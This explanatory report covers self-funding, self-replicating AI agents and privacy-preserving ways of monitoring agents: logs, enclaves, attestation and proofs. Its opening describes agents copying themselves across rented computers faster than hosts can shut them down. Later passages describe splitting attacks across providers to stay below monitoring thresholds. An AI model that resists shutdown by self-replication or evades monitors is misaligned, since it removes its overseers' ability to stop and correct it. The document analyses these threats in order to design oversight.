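An agent that could rent its own computers would be harder to stop, because it could replace any provider that cut it off. According to the 2026 paper *Self-Sovereign Agent*, such an agent would have to work without supervision, cover its own costs, move or copy itself between computers, and adapt when conditions changed.

To pay its own way, its expected revenue over a given period must satisfy this condition:

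expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + cloud computing + transaction fees + failed attempts

If an agent runs on only one computer, the host can turn it off however much money it makes. To survive a shutdown, the agent needs to start copies of itself on other machines. According to *Self-Sovereign Agent*, it can persist if new copies appear faster than people take them down. For example, if a group of agents starts five copies a week and hosts remove three, the group will keep growing.

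That condition is too simple when the copies share a dependency. Twenty copies on twenty computers could all fail on the same day if they used the same model provider. *Self-Sovereign Agent* predicts that agents that share profits with their developer will appear before fully independent ones, because most developers will want to be paid. If those agents also share a wallet with the developer, the developer could stop them by withdrawing the money.

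Many of the parts an agent needs to pay for and copy itself already exist. It can hold cryptocurrency, use it to pay for access to a model or a cloud computer, and install a copy of itself on that computer with ordinary software tools. Earning a steady profit is harder. MiniMax, an AI company, says that its M2.5 model can run for about $1 an hour, or $168 a week. The builder of an agent that wrote more than 2,000 blog posts reported that it earned about $200 in a week. An agent with those earnings and that running cost would have only about $32 a week left for all its other costs, which looks like a thin margin. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different systems.

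*Self-Sovereign Agent* also cites the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects on which agents had a success rate of 2.5%. That figure is from 2025, and models have improved so much since then that it is a poor guide to what they can do now. Even a capable agent has to find customers. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, described more than a dozen emails to the news site Futurism from agents asking for money or paid work. A company called iLands had sent them. One agent wrote that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 outside the platform, and that a service it advertised had received no orders in 26 days.

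As Tangermann observed, Futurism had no reason to buy articles that it could generate for free with ChatGPT. The agents may have exaggerated their hardship to win sympathy, and we can't tell from one company's agents how well the best ones would do. Still, an agent is unlikely to support itself by selling something that customers can easily get from another AI.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* replies that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow field, or only some of the time, and that costs are falling. An agent could also start with money, which is easier. At $1 an hour, the treasury agent's $1 million would pay to run a model for more than a century without any revenue. Losing its only computer is a much more immediate threat to such an agent than running out of money.

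### The treasury agent and the private assistant

Suppose the treasury agent runs an open-weight model inside its enclave, receives invoices by email and holds some of its money in a stablecoin. The members' quickest way to stop suspicious payments is to persuade the computer's owner to turn it off, though this could lock up the money.

| What the treasury agent needs | Who controls it | What they can see | Narrow intervention | Broad intervention |
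|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented computer | Its owner | That a job is running, but not its contents | Turn off the machine | Turn off every machine on the site |
| Secure enclave | Chip manufacturer | Nothing inside it | None that would reliably stop the agent | Stop certifying that type of chip |
| Internet connection | Internet provider | Destinations and volume of traffic | Block the agent's address | Disconnect the site |
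| Invoices | Email provider | Messages, unless the sender encrypted them | Close the agent's mailbox | Suspend the service for everyone |
| Exchange rates | Data service | The agent's requests | Refuse those requests | Turn off the feed |
| Blockchain | Validators acting together | Payments, but not the reasons for them | Exclude the agent's payments | Halt the blockchain |
| Stablecoin | Its issuer | Payments in that coin | Freeze the agent's balance | Freeze the coin for everyone |

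Outsiders may find it hard to stop the private assistant without also affecting its user. For example, an email provider that cannot tell the two apart may have to lock both out of the mailbox.

| What the private assistant needs | Who controls it | What they can see | Narrow intervention | Broad intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | The user | Everything stored on it | Close the assistant | Turn off the computer |
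| Downloaded model | The user, not its developer | The user can see how the assistant uses it, but the developer cannot | Delete the user's copy | Remove the model from download sites, leaving existing copies in use |
| Assistant software | The user, and its maker if updates install automatically | The maker sees whatever the software reports back | Turn off one feature | Disable the software for all users |
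| Internet connection | Internet provider | Destinations and volume of traffic | Block one service | Disconnect the household |
| Email | Email provider | Messages, unless the sender encrypted them | Revoke the assistant's access, if it has a separate login | Lock the mailbox |
| Payments | Bank | Payee and amount | Decline a payment | Freeze the account |

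## Monitoring an agent without exposing its users

Anyone who can see an agent's activity has to decide how closely to watch it and how much of it to keep. A company that checks every step and stores everything will catch more mistakes, but it will also build a detailed record of what its customers do. Chan and colleagues point out that if agents take over many of the things people now do themselves, information about the agents may amount to information about their users. This information may also be easier to collect, since most of it passes through an operator.

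### Live checks and stored records

Chan and colleagues compare real-time monitoring and activity logs to two ways of policing a messaging app. A filter can delete a harmful message as soon as somebody sends it, without anyone keeping a copy, whereas a chat log lets an investigator read the conversation afterwards. Real-time monitoring works like the filter, with software that checks each of the agent's actions against a set of rules and can block it or pause it until the user confirms it.

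A live check works best when the rules are clear. For the company whose hosted agent pays its suppliers, it could catch a payment above the limit, a password in an outgoing email, or an attempt to use an unauthorised tool. It could also flag behaviour that is merely unusual, such as an agent starting hundreds of sub-agents. It would probably miss a good forgery, because a plausible payment to a plausible supplier breaks no rule.

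If the company discovers the fraud a month later, it needs an activity log to find out which email fooled the agent and whether the same sender fooled it again. Investigators can also study logs to find new kinds of misbehaviour and write live checks for them. But the log also contains the company's correspondence with its honest suppliers, and a hacker who breaks into the operator's systems can read all of it.

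Some harms don't show up in any single session. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds, interviews and hires staff for a company. If it were biased against older applicants, each rejection might still have a plausible reason, and investigators would see the pattern only by comparing hundreds of decisions, perhaps from many companies using the same agent. Detecting such harms means keeping records for a long time, possibly longer than the agent lasts. A user can close one agent and start another with the same instructions and memory, so investigators may have to link the two agents' logs.

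Other harms involve several agents, such as collusion between two shops' pricing agents. Each price may look reasonable by itself, and the evidence is that the prices move together. Chan and colleagues suggest that a live monitor could look for this correlation, but it would need data from both competitors. Detecting the least noticeable harms therefore tends to require the most information about people who have done nothing wrong.

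### Limiting who can read the records

An operator can keep a log without giving all its staff or every regulator full access to it. Chan and colleagues distinguish three levels of detail, which the table applies to the hiring agent.

| Level of detail | What an auditor would see | Question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregated | The share of applicants in each age group that the agent rejected | Is there a pattern of bias? |
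| De-identified | Each application, with a code instead of a name | Did the agent treat similar applicants differently? |
| Identifiable | A named applicant's file and the agent's reasons | Why did this person not get the job? |

The operator can also control how many records an auditor sees. It might hand over everything, answer only approved searches, or release particular records to someone who shows a compelling need. Chan and colleagues recommend giving each party the least access its legitimate purpose requires, and suggest that an independent adjudicator could approve requests about specific users. A regulator could start with the aggregated figures and apply for named files only if the figures looked wrong.

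Sometimes a regulator needs names from the start. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission collects the identities of traders above a certain size so that it can add up each one's trading across accounts and brokers. A regulator of trading agents would likewise need to add up the trading of twenty agents if one person ran them all.

An agent's log can identify people even after their names are removed, because it might include somebody's CV or a year of their emails. Aggregated figures are safer, especially with differential privacy, which adds carefully measured random noise so that the results barely change whether or not any one person's data are included.

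Software can also summarise sessions without staff reading them. For example, a language model could describe each session in one anonymous sentence and group similar descriptions. Staff could see only groups of at least 1,000 sessions. This would show an operator what most people use its agents for, but it would be poor at finding a rare attack, because the minimum group size that protects individuals would also hide a group of ten attackers.

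How long to keep a log depends on how long the harm takes to appear. Thirty days may be enough to investigate a fraudulent payment but is too short to find bias in a year's hiring. An operator could compromise by deleting interview transcripts after a month or two and keeping a coded list of decisions for longer.

Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, call the underlying problem a paradox of traceability. Their paper came out of a three-day workshop in Valencia, where 30 experts discussed future uses of agents and what might go wrong. One example was an agent that monitors a household's devices for security. Somebody has to monitor the agent too, and the records could then serve a purpose the household never agreed to. The experts' suggestions include logs with several layers of access, tamper-evident records, and shorter retention for routine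 activity than for evidence of an incident. These are proposals for research that the workshop didn't test.

Jenkins and colleagues offer a sensible way to judge such a system. Developers, regulators, courts and affected users should each be able to answer the questions they are entitled to ask, without seeing irrelevant personal information. The treasury's members could apply this to their own agent by having the enclave encrypt its log and splitting the key, so that three of five elected members had to agree before anyone could read an entry. They should keep the log off the blockchain because they couldn't delete it from there.

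### The cost of false alarms

Suppose an operator handles 1,000,000 sessions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its detector catches 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. On an average day:

harmful sessions flagged = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

harmless sessions flagged = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

share of flagged sessions that are harmful = 9.5 ÷ 1,009.5 ≈ 0.9%

Harmful sessions are so rare that more than 99% of the detector's alarms are false, even though the detector sounds accurate. If staff read every flagged session, they would read about 365,000 harmless ones a year, including some people's medical records and legal advice. At ten minutes per session, the reading would take 168 hours a day, enough to occupy 21 people working eight-hour shifts with no days off. The operator would still miss a harmful session every two days.

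People who use agents heavily would be especially exposed to false alarms. An agent that runs ten sessions a day runs 3,650 a year. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless sessions at random, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵⁰, or about 97%. Real errors probably aren't random, so a security researcher who handles attack code at work might set off dozens of alarms while other people set off none.

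A second automated check could keep many of these people's sessions from reaching staff. If it passed 90% of the harmful sessions and 5% of the harmless ones to staff, they would read about 50 harmless sessions a day instead of 1,000, and roughly 15% of the sessions they read would be harmful. The operator would miss about one more harmful session a day. This assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first, which is unlikely if both use similar models.

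Keeping some records could also reduce the amount that staff have to read. Suppose the million daily sessions come from 100,000 accounts with ten each, and staff investigate only accounts with at least three alarms in 30 days. About 360 harmless accounts would reach that threshold through random errors, whereas staff who investigated every alarm would face 30,000 false ones over the same period. An attacker with ten harmful sessions would almost certainly reach the threshold. The operator would need to store only the alarms and account numbers, and could delete the text.

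That method fails when an attacker divides the work into steps that each look harmless, because the detector doesn't flag any of them. To find such an attack, software has to analyse the text of several sessions together, so somebody has to keep the text.

### What AI companies keep in late 2026

AI companies say they want more data from users of their strongest models mainly because misuse can be spread across separate conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and later ask in another about remote access or what security tools can detect.

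Many business customers had negotiated zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no prompts or responses after processing a request. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, stopped offering this by default for its most capable models on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the company now keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days, including when customers reach the models through another company's cloud. The rule also applies to Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic added to the list in *Covered Models* on 9 November. The change did not affect people on consumer plans, whose data Anthropic already kept.

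Anthropic hopes to catch attacks that take many requests, such as espionage and extortion campaigns and "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which somebody sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can do so in limited circumstances, such as when software flags possible harm, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

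Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular, and in a risk report quoted by Axios it acknowledged "real risks to our business success". Banks and other regulated companies found the rule particularly difficult because they face strict limits on who may see their clients' information. In September, Anthropic announced an alternative developed with more than 100 customers. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that customers can store the activity data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of these data for stolen passwords and signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. It sends any alerts to the customer's own staff.

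The system reached public beta in November. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the alerts contain no prompts or responses, and that the system also looks for agents exceeding their users' intentions, for example by breaking into an internal database. As a stopgap, some customers may use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications, though Anthropic still applies its live checks.

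OpenAI's API lets other companies' software use its models. OpenAI keeps logs from the API for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law or safety requires it. In August the company previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for checking zero-retention customers' activity across several sessions. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer stores the content and automated systems examine it. OpenAI learns only the category and severity of a suspected problem. Customers who want to appeal can show OpenAI the conversation.

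OpenAI's terms also allow it to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, after written notice. It can then store their content encrypted, with no human review unless the law requires it. If it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it can instead keep flagged content and have staff read it. Even with zero retention, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse so that staff can review them.

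| Arrangement | Who holds the content | Which staff can read flagged content |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's default for its API | OpenAI, usually for up to 30 days | OpenAI's |
| OpenAI's zero retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer | The customer's |
| OpenAI's encrypted retention | OpenAI | None of OpenAI's, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI's retention for severe risks | OpenAI, if its software flags the content | OpenAI's |
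| Anthropic's default for its strongest models | Anthropic or the cloud provider, for 30 days | Approved reviewers |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | The customer's |

Pogorelec reports that when customers use Claude through Google-managed services, Google operates the new safeguards and the data stay in Google's environment. For Google's own models, Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that a "no-logging" option still kept logs for 72 hours.

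Customers who run agents should check which parts of a service their zero-retention agreement covers. OpenAI's dedicated API endpoint for agents isn't eligible for zero retention, and the company keeps the data such an agent needs for its task until the customer deletes them. Customers who want zero retention can instead build an agent on an eligible endpoint and store its memory themselves. Any outside tool the agent uses will have its own retention policy.

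Letting the customer investigate alerts protects privacy better than having the AI company do it. A bank's security team can already see the bank's data, so a false alarm exposes much less. The arrangement works well when somebody has stolen an employee's password or an agent has exceeded its instructions, because the bank wants to know. It works less well when the customer is planning an attack, because the customer would receive the alerts. OpenAI's system seems stronger in that case because the company learns enough to suspend the account, but its staff can't tell whether the alarm was false without seeing the text.

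Neither company published error rates when it announced its system, so it is hard to tell how well they work. Customers also have to trust that the provider's software reads their data only for safety, although running the monitor inside a secure enclave could help them check this. Individuals get little benefit so far. Axios reported that OpenAI's zero-retention controls don't apply to its consumer plans, so people who want that level of privacy have a reason to run a model themselves.

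### Splitting a task between providers

Pogorelec reports that Anthropic documented an operation against about 50 organisations in which an agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A provider that keeps records may be able to connect such sessions if they all take place on its service. But Chan and colleagues warned that users can combine systems from different companies, and no single system may do enough to attract attention.

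Suppose an attack takes six suspicious requests, and each provider investigates any customer who makes three in a month. An attacker who sends two requests to each of three providers stays below every threshold. Keeping records for a year instead of a month wouldn't help, because each provider would still have only two of the six requests. The attacker could also use an open-weight model for the most incriminating steps and send the providers only innocuous ones.

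Providers could share their alerts, but they would need a common way to identify each customer, which would also make it possible to track innocent people across services. Sharing details only after one provider has confirmed an attack would be less intrusive but slower. The intended victim may be better placed to notice the attack, as Hugging Face was, because all the steps eventually lead to its systems.

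The best place for an honest company to combine records from its agent's various providers is on its own computers. The company is entitled to see all the records, and it can reconstruct what the agent did without any provider learning about the others. This is another advantage of customer-held logs, but only if the company collects them from every service and somebody looks at them.

### Record-keeping and data minimisation in European law

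European law gives operators reasons both to keep records and to delete them. The EU's AI Act requires record-keeping, human oversight and monitoring after release for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to use no more personal data than their purpose needs, a principle called data minimisation, and limits how long they may store it.

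The GDPR already applies, but the EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents*. For now, an operator in Europe may therefore have a stronger legal reason to limit its logs than to extend them. But the GDPR also requires organisations to demonstrate that they comply with it, as Jenkins and colleagues point out, and that is difficult without any records.

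Many agents will never fall under the high-risk rules. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but an agent is high-risk only if it is a regulated product or safety component, or is meant for use in one of eight listed areas. A hiring agent would normally qualify because employment is one of those areas, but a personal assistant that books restaurants would not.

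The duties to monitor an agent and to minimise data conflict less than they appear to, because data minimisation forbids only unnecessary data. An operator that must check its hiring agent for bias has a good reason to record applicants' ages, since a log without them could not reveal bias against older people. Keeping every interview recording for ten years would be harder to justify. The operator therefore has to decide what each part of the log is for and how long that purpose lasts.

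Those decisions are hard to make in advance for agents. Under the GDPR, organisations must assess the privacy risks of some kinds of data processing before they begin, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this works best when the processing is fairly stable. But an agent may decide what information it needs as it works. An agent booking a medical appointment may properly give the clinic the user's medical history but should withhold their bank balance. To check whether the agent got this right, a monitor has to read both the history and the balance.

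Human oversight also requires more than a log. Jenkins and colleagues argue that the supervisor needs the power to intervene, the authority to use it, enough understanding of the situation, and a procedure to follow. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 research papers, technical documents and other sources on agents, and found much less public information about these things than about logging. Monitoring records were clearly visible in 37 sources, but only six made clear where somebody could step in before an action took effect. Two clearly described how to recover from a mistake, and one how an affected person could challenge a decision. Shi and DiFranzo deliberately chose detailed sources, and they looked only at public information, so companies may have controls that they don't disclose. Still, an operator that invests only in logs may only be able to review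 an accident after it happens.

### Checks on the user's own device

No provider monitors the private assistant, but its user can install a separate program that inspects each action before the assistant takes it. For example, a simple rule against sending password-reset codes to unfamiliar sites would stop the attack that OpenAI warned its users about. The program's records could stay on the user's computer.

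The program needs to be separate from the assistant because an attacker who has tricked the assistant could also tell it to turn off its own safeguards. If the program relies on a language model too, the same trick might work on both. A program that follows fixed rules is less flexible but harder to trick, so it is a better choice for controlling the most damaging actions.

A program that warns only the user raises few objections, but reporting to a company or the police raises objections familiar from the dispute over encrypted messaging. End-to-end encryption stops platforms from checking photos against the digital fingerprints of known child-abuse images. Supporters of on-device scanning want the sender's phone to check each photo before encrypting it, so that the platform can detect abuse without reading ordinary messages. Opponents reply that encryption offers much less privacy if software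 on the phone can report a message's contents before the phone sends it.

They also worry about who controls the list of forbidden material. Once every phone has the scanning software, a government could demand that the list include political images, and users would struggle to find out, because a fingerprint doesn't show what it matches. This concern is greater for agents, because "suspicious behaviour" could cover almost anything, whereas a list of known images is fairly specific. Software that has to judge behaviour is also likely to raise more false alarms than software that looks for copies of a photo.

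A program that checks everything an assistant does is also a security risk. It must be able to read the user's email, files and payments, so a flaw in it could expose all of them. If millions of people had to install the same program, one flaw would affect them all.

Compulsory reporting would also be easy to avoid. The private assistant's user controls the computer and has a copy of the model, so a criminal could delete the checking program, while honest users would probably leave it running. Preventing deletion would require computers that cannot run a model without approved monitoring software. Their owners would then lose much of the independence that led them to run their own assistant, and criminals could still use older machines.

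A local check is therefore worth having to protect the user, but it can do little to protect other people from a user who means harm. The services the assistant relies on have to provide that protection. The bank can still question an odd payment, and the email provider can block a flood of fraudulent messages, without seeing what is on the user's computer.

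## Proving that safety rules were followed without revealing the data

Users can delete a safety check that runs on their own computers, while a provider that runs the check on its servers can usually read everything the agent does. A secure enclave may avoid both problems. The provider runs the model and the safety check together inside the enclave, where the user can't remove the check and the provider can't read the data.

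### A safety check inside an enclave

Suppose the private assistant's model is too weak for some tasks, so the assistant sends those to a larger model that a company hosts in an enclave. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a prototype of such a connection, between a user's own device and a model on an Nvidia chip. With a safety check added, it could work like this:

1. The assistant and the enclave agree on a new encryption key for the session.
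2. The enclave sends an attestation that covers both the key and the programs it has loaded. The attestation identifies the programs by a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them. The assistant checks the chip manufacturer's signature, compares the hash with that of an approved version, and disconnects if either is wrong.
3. The assistant encrypts its request, and the company's other computers pass it along without being able to read it.
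4. Inside the enclave, the model writes a reply. A safety classifier, usually a smaller model, examines the request and the reply for signs of misuse and can block the reply.
5. The enclave sends the encrypted reply to the assistant and erases the text. If the classifier found a problem, the enclave also sends the company a signal in an agreed format, such as an account number, "fraud" and "high severity".

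The company could then suspend the account without reading the conversation. It may also not want the owner of the computer to copy its model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that one enclave can hide both the user's data and the model's parameters.

| Party | What it learns | What stays hidden from it |
|---|---|---|
| User | The reply, and which programs ran | The model's parameters |
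| Company that owns the model | When the account was active, roughly how much text it sent, and any signal | The request and the reply |
| Owner of the computer | That an enclave is running, and how much data passes through it | The request, the reply and the model's parameters |
| Auditor | Which programs the enclave runs | Every user's text |

The format of the signal limits how much it can reveal. With four categories and four levels of severity, there are 17 possible outcomes, counting no signal, so the company learns at most about 4 bits per session. But even one bit can do harm if the category is "plans to join a strike", so users need to know what the classifier detects as well as how much it can report.

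### What companies offer

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a service that handles requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple requires that its staff never have access to a user's data, even during processing, and that the system keep none of it after replying, including in logs. The service launched in 2024 on Apple's own hardware. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes its extension to Nvidia chips in Google's data centres, for work that includes agents' use of tools. Apple's devices will accept only software that Apple has approved, which the company publishes for outsiders to inspect. The announcement does not describe any monitoring for misuse.

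Google's similar service, Private AI Compute, launched in November 2025 and does include a safety check. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) report on an audit that Google commissioned from the security company NCC Group. They found that "AI Safety Modules" running in enclaves filter each reply for copyrighted material and breaches of Google's policies. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), administrators cannot access users' data even in an emergency, and requests never include the user's identity. This protects privacy, but it probably makes it easier for Google to block a bad reply than to find out who keeps asking for one.

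NCC Group spent 100 working days on the project and concluded that the service protects users well against a rogue employee. It does not protect them against Google as a whole, because Google designs the chips that process the data and runs the system that checks whether servers are genuine. At launch, outside experts could not yet inspect the attestations, though Google planned to allow this.

*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on LessWrong, reports that Meta's Private Processing service for WhatsApp uses a separate enclave to check whether summaries of users' messages meet Meta's standards. The essay also notes that Apple's service passes along 8 bits of fraud-detection information when it issues access tokens. Apple doesn't disclose what these bits mean, and they are enough to sort users into 256 groups, although Apple processes them only inside its enclave.

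Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (June 2025) describes early work on a system in which a small trusted program decrypts each request and passes it to the chips that run the model. A separate server releases the decryption keys only after checking that program's attestation. Anthropic suggested that a later version might run the model only with a safety classifier's signature. This would be a stronger safeguard than a filter that someone could disconnect.

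Businesses can also buy private hosting. Cohere's *Security Model* says customers don't need to trust either the AI company or the cloud provider, although some of the low-level software is closed to inspection.

Google's and Meta's filters examine individual replies. To catch an attack spread over several sessions, an enclave would have to store something between them, such as a count of alarms for each account. That would weaken a promise to keep nothing and give the computer's owner a reason to tamper. Allen and colleagues explain that a dishonest owner can interrupt an enclave and restore it to an earlier state, which would erase the latest alarms. Groups of enclaves can prevent this by keeping count for one another, though this slows them down somewhat.

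### Attaching proof to an agent's reply

Sometimes a stranger dealing with somebody else's agent needs proof. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system for this, using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, as a chatbot on the messaging service Telegram. The chatbot's developer wants to keep the agent's instructions secret but also prove that a particular guardrail, a program that checks the agent's messages or actions, was running.

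The developer puts the guardrail and the agent in an enclave. For each reply, the enclave signs a document containing two hashes:

- hash of the program, including the guardrail
- hash of the user's message and the agent's reply

The user computes the same hashes from the published guardrail code and the conversation. If they match and the signature is genuine, the guardrail ran on that reply. Jin and colleagues changed the guardrail's code 10 times, and the attestation and the reply 100 times each, and the check detected every change.

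Running the agent in an enclave made replies 25% to 38% slower. Producing the proof took another tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The computer cost $0.192 an hour, compared with about $0.01 for the smallest ordinary one that could run the agent. These delays and this price seem acceptable for an agent that gives financial advice or handles payments.

The guardrail's safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of its alarms were false. Users would still receive a valid proof with each unsafe reply it missed. The classifier also ran outside the enclave, on a service that the guardrail contacted over the internet, so users had to trust that service too. The design doesn't hide conversations from the agent's developer, because its purpose is to protect the developer's secrets.

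Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, apply the same idea to testing a whole model. The company could train its model on the test questions if the auditor shared them, and the model could leak if the company handed it over. In their system, the auditor's test and the company's model are loaded into an enclave, which runs the test and publishes only the score and hashes of the model and the test. When people later use the model in another enclave, they receive proof that it is the one that was tested.

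Their prototype tested a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The enclave had no graphics chip, so it produced fewer than two tokens (short pieces of text) per second, compared with 202 on an unprotected graphics chip. Every 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves on newer graphics chips could reduce the overhead to about five times. That would be affordable for an occasional audit, which is a smaller job than serving millions of users.

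### Zero-knowledge proofs and encrypted computation

A zero-knowledge proof can do a similar job without a trusted chip. Allen and colleagues describe the usual method. The person running the model publishes a commitment to it, which is a value that fixes the model's parameters without disclosing them, and a second commitment to the input. They then publish the output *y* and a proof that

*y* = *f*(*x*)

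where *f* is the committed model and *x* is the committed input.

Checking the proof takes little enough computation for a smart contract to do it, so the treasury's members could use a contract that pays an invoice only if there is proof that a fraud classifier approved it. The invoice would stay private. Allen and colleagues mention a demonstration by NovaNet in which an agent used a model to decide whether to authorise a payment, produced a proof and recorded the proof's hash on a blockchain.

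Producing a proof takes orders of magnitude longer than running the model. A proof for a model with 18 million parameters takes a minute or so, which would be acceptable if the treasury had a small fraud classifier and paid a few invoices a day. Proving would be far too slow for a large model that had to answer people immediately. Specialised systems such as zkLLM and DeepProve can produce proofs for language models, but Allen and colleagues still consider them early-stage infrastructure. Most proof systems also round the model's numbers to save time, so a borderline invoice might pass the ordinary classifier and fail the rounded version used in the proof.

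Other methods need less computation, but each has a weakness. In "optimistic" systems, someone posts a result with a deposit, and others have a limited time to dispute it. If they do, a smart contract repeatedly halves the disputed part of the computation until it finds a single step to check, which takes about 30 rounds for a billion steps. If the result is wrong, whoever posted it loses their deposit. But challengers need to see the input, so this method is unsuitable for private data.

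Statistical proofs check a random path through the model's calculations and add only milliseconds. They are good at catching a company that secretly substitutes a cheaper or less safe model, but they do not yet reliably catch one that fabricates the whole calculation.

In principle, a company could avoid both trusted chips and proofs by running the safety check on data that stays encrypted, which is called fully homomorphic encryption. Anderson and colleagues judge this to be many orders of magnitude too slow for AI, and reach a similar conclusion about splitting the computation among several companies so that none sees the data. Such methods can handle simple tasks like producing a digital signature, but running a modern model takes millions to billions of times more computation.

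### Proving where money came from

Zero-knowledge proofs are much more practical when the rule is simple and involves no AI model. Suppose 1,000 people each pay the same amount of cryptocurrency into a smart contract and later withdraw it to new addresses, so that nobody can match the withdrawals to the deposits. Three of the deposits came from a thief. The treasury agent made one of the other deposits and wants to pay a supplier who refuses stolen money.

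In a design called a privacy pool, somebody publishes a list of the 997 deposits with no known link to the theft. The agent proves that its deposit is on the list, which the thief can't do, and that it has not already withdrawn the money. The supplier learns that the payment didn't come from the thief's three deposits, but not which of the 997 it came from.

How much privacy this gives depends on how many deposits are on the list. If there were only five, the supplier would have a 20% chance of guessing the right one. The proof also works as a safeguard only if the list excludes stolen money, and money from a theft that nobody has noticed yet would pass. Whoever compiles the list also gains some power over everyone in the pool, because leaving out a political opponent's deposit could make that person's money hard to spend.

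### When one agent hires another

Agents can pass parts of a job to other agents, so a user may need assurance about agents they have never heard of. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) that delegating to an untrusted agent is safer when the work is easy to check and requires little background information. Tasks that require more context expose more private data.

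For example, the treasury agent might ask a bookkeeping agent to examine a foreign invoice, and the bookkeeper might hire a translation agent. The bookkeeper could check the translator's attestation and include a hash of it in its own attestation. The treasury agent would then need to check only the bookkeeper's attestation, as long as it knew that the bookkeeper's program rejected unapproved translators. The bookkeeper could also remove the supplier's bank details before sending the invoice on.

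This only works if every agent in the chain is strict about which other agents it accepts. If the bookkeeper's program accepts any translator that can produce an attestation, its own attestation provides no useful evidence about the translation. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that small misunderstandings can spread along a chain when each agent carries out any instruction that its safety filters don't forbid. The treasury could therefore pay the wrong person even if every agent proved that it had followed its rules.

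### Choosing and updating the rule

All these methods prove that a particular rule was applied, but somebody still has to decide whether the rule is good. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise their system as proof of safety. A fraud classifier could run exactly as promised and still approve a well-forged invoice.

Allen and colleagues describe oracles, systems that can prove that data came from a particular website. If the treasury agent accepted only invoices that an oracle had fetched from the supplier's own billing page, an attacker could no longer succeed with just a forged email. The attacker would have to break into the supplier's site or get a false supplier onto the approved list.

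Designers also have to decide whether to publish the classifier. If it is public, anyone can check it for bias or hidden surveillance, but attackers can test their own copy until they find something it misses. Jin and colleagues point out that a dishonest developer could do the same and then show users a valid proof alongside misleading financial advice. A secret classifier is harder to evade, but users can't tell whether it also flags criticism of the government.

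A reasonable compromise would be to keep the classifier secret, publish its hash, and let independent auditors test it inside an enclave. Users would have to trust the auditors, but they would at least know the company was still using the version the auditors had tested. That matters because the company will need to update the classifier as attackers adapt. If users' software accepts every update automatically, the company can change the rule whenever it likes, but requiring outside approval for each update gives attackers longer to exploit a known weakness. The company could publish emergency updates immediately in a public log and have auditors review them within a few days.

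The LessWrong essay on private AI clouds expresses doubt that companies can strike this balance, because a provider that can see messages matching certain criteria could expand the criteria. It suggests that the system itself should publish verifiable figures on how often people access private messages. These figures would not prevent abuse, but they would make a sudden increase in access difficult to hide.

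Human review is also harder when nobody can read the flagged text. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, suggests sending it to a second private AI system that makes the decision. This would avoid exposing the text to staff, but if both systems misjudged a user, that user would still need a way to show the conversation to a person.

An attestation can also miss settings that affect how a program behaves. Gloria Z cites an audit of Meta's WhatsApp design, by the security company Trail of Bits, that emphasised this problem. If a setting outside the attestation turned off the safety classifier, the hash would still match. Auditors therefore need to check what the hash includes as well as whether it matches.

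A regulator also could not tell from an attestation whether the same company was running an unmonitored model in a second enclave, because an attestation covers only the enclave that produced it. Gloria Z calculates that 1% of a data centre with 10,000 advanced chips could perform 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in one proposed treaty on AI training, in about 100 days. To show that it was running nothing else, the company would have to account for all of its chips, perhaps using measurements of power use and network traffic.

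### Physical attacks on enclaves

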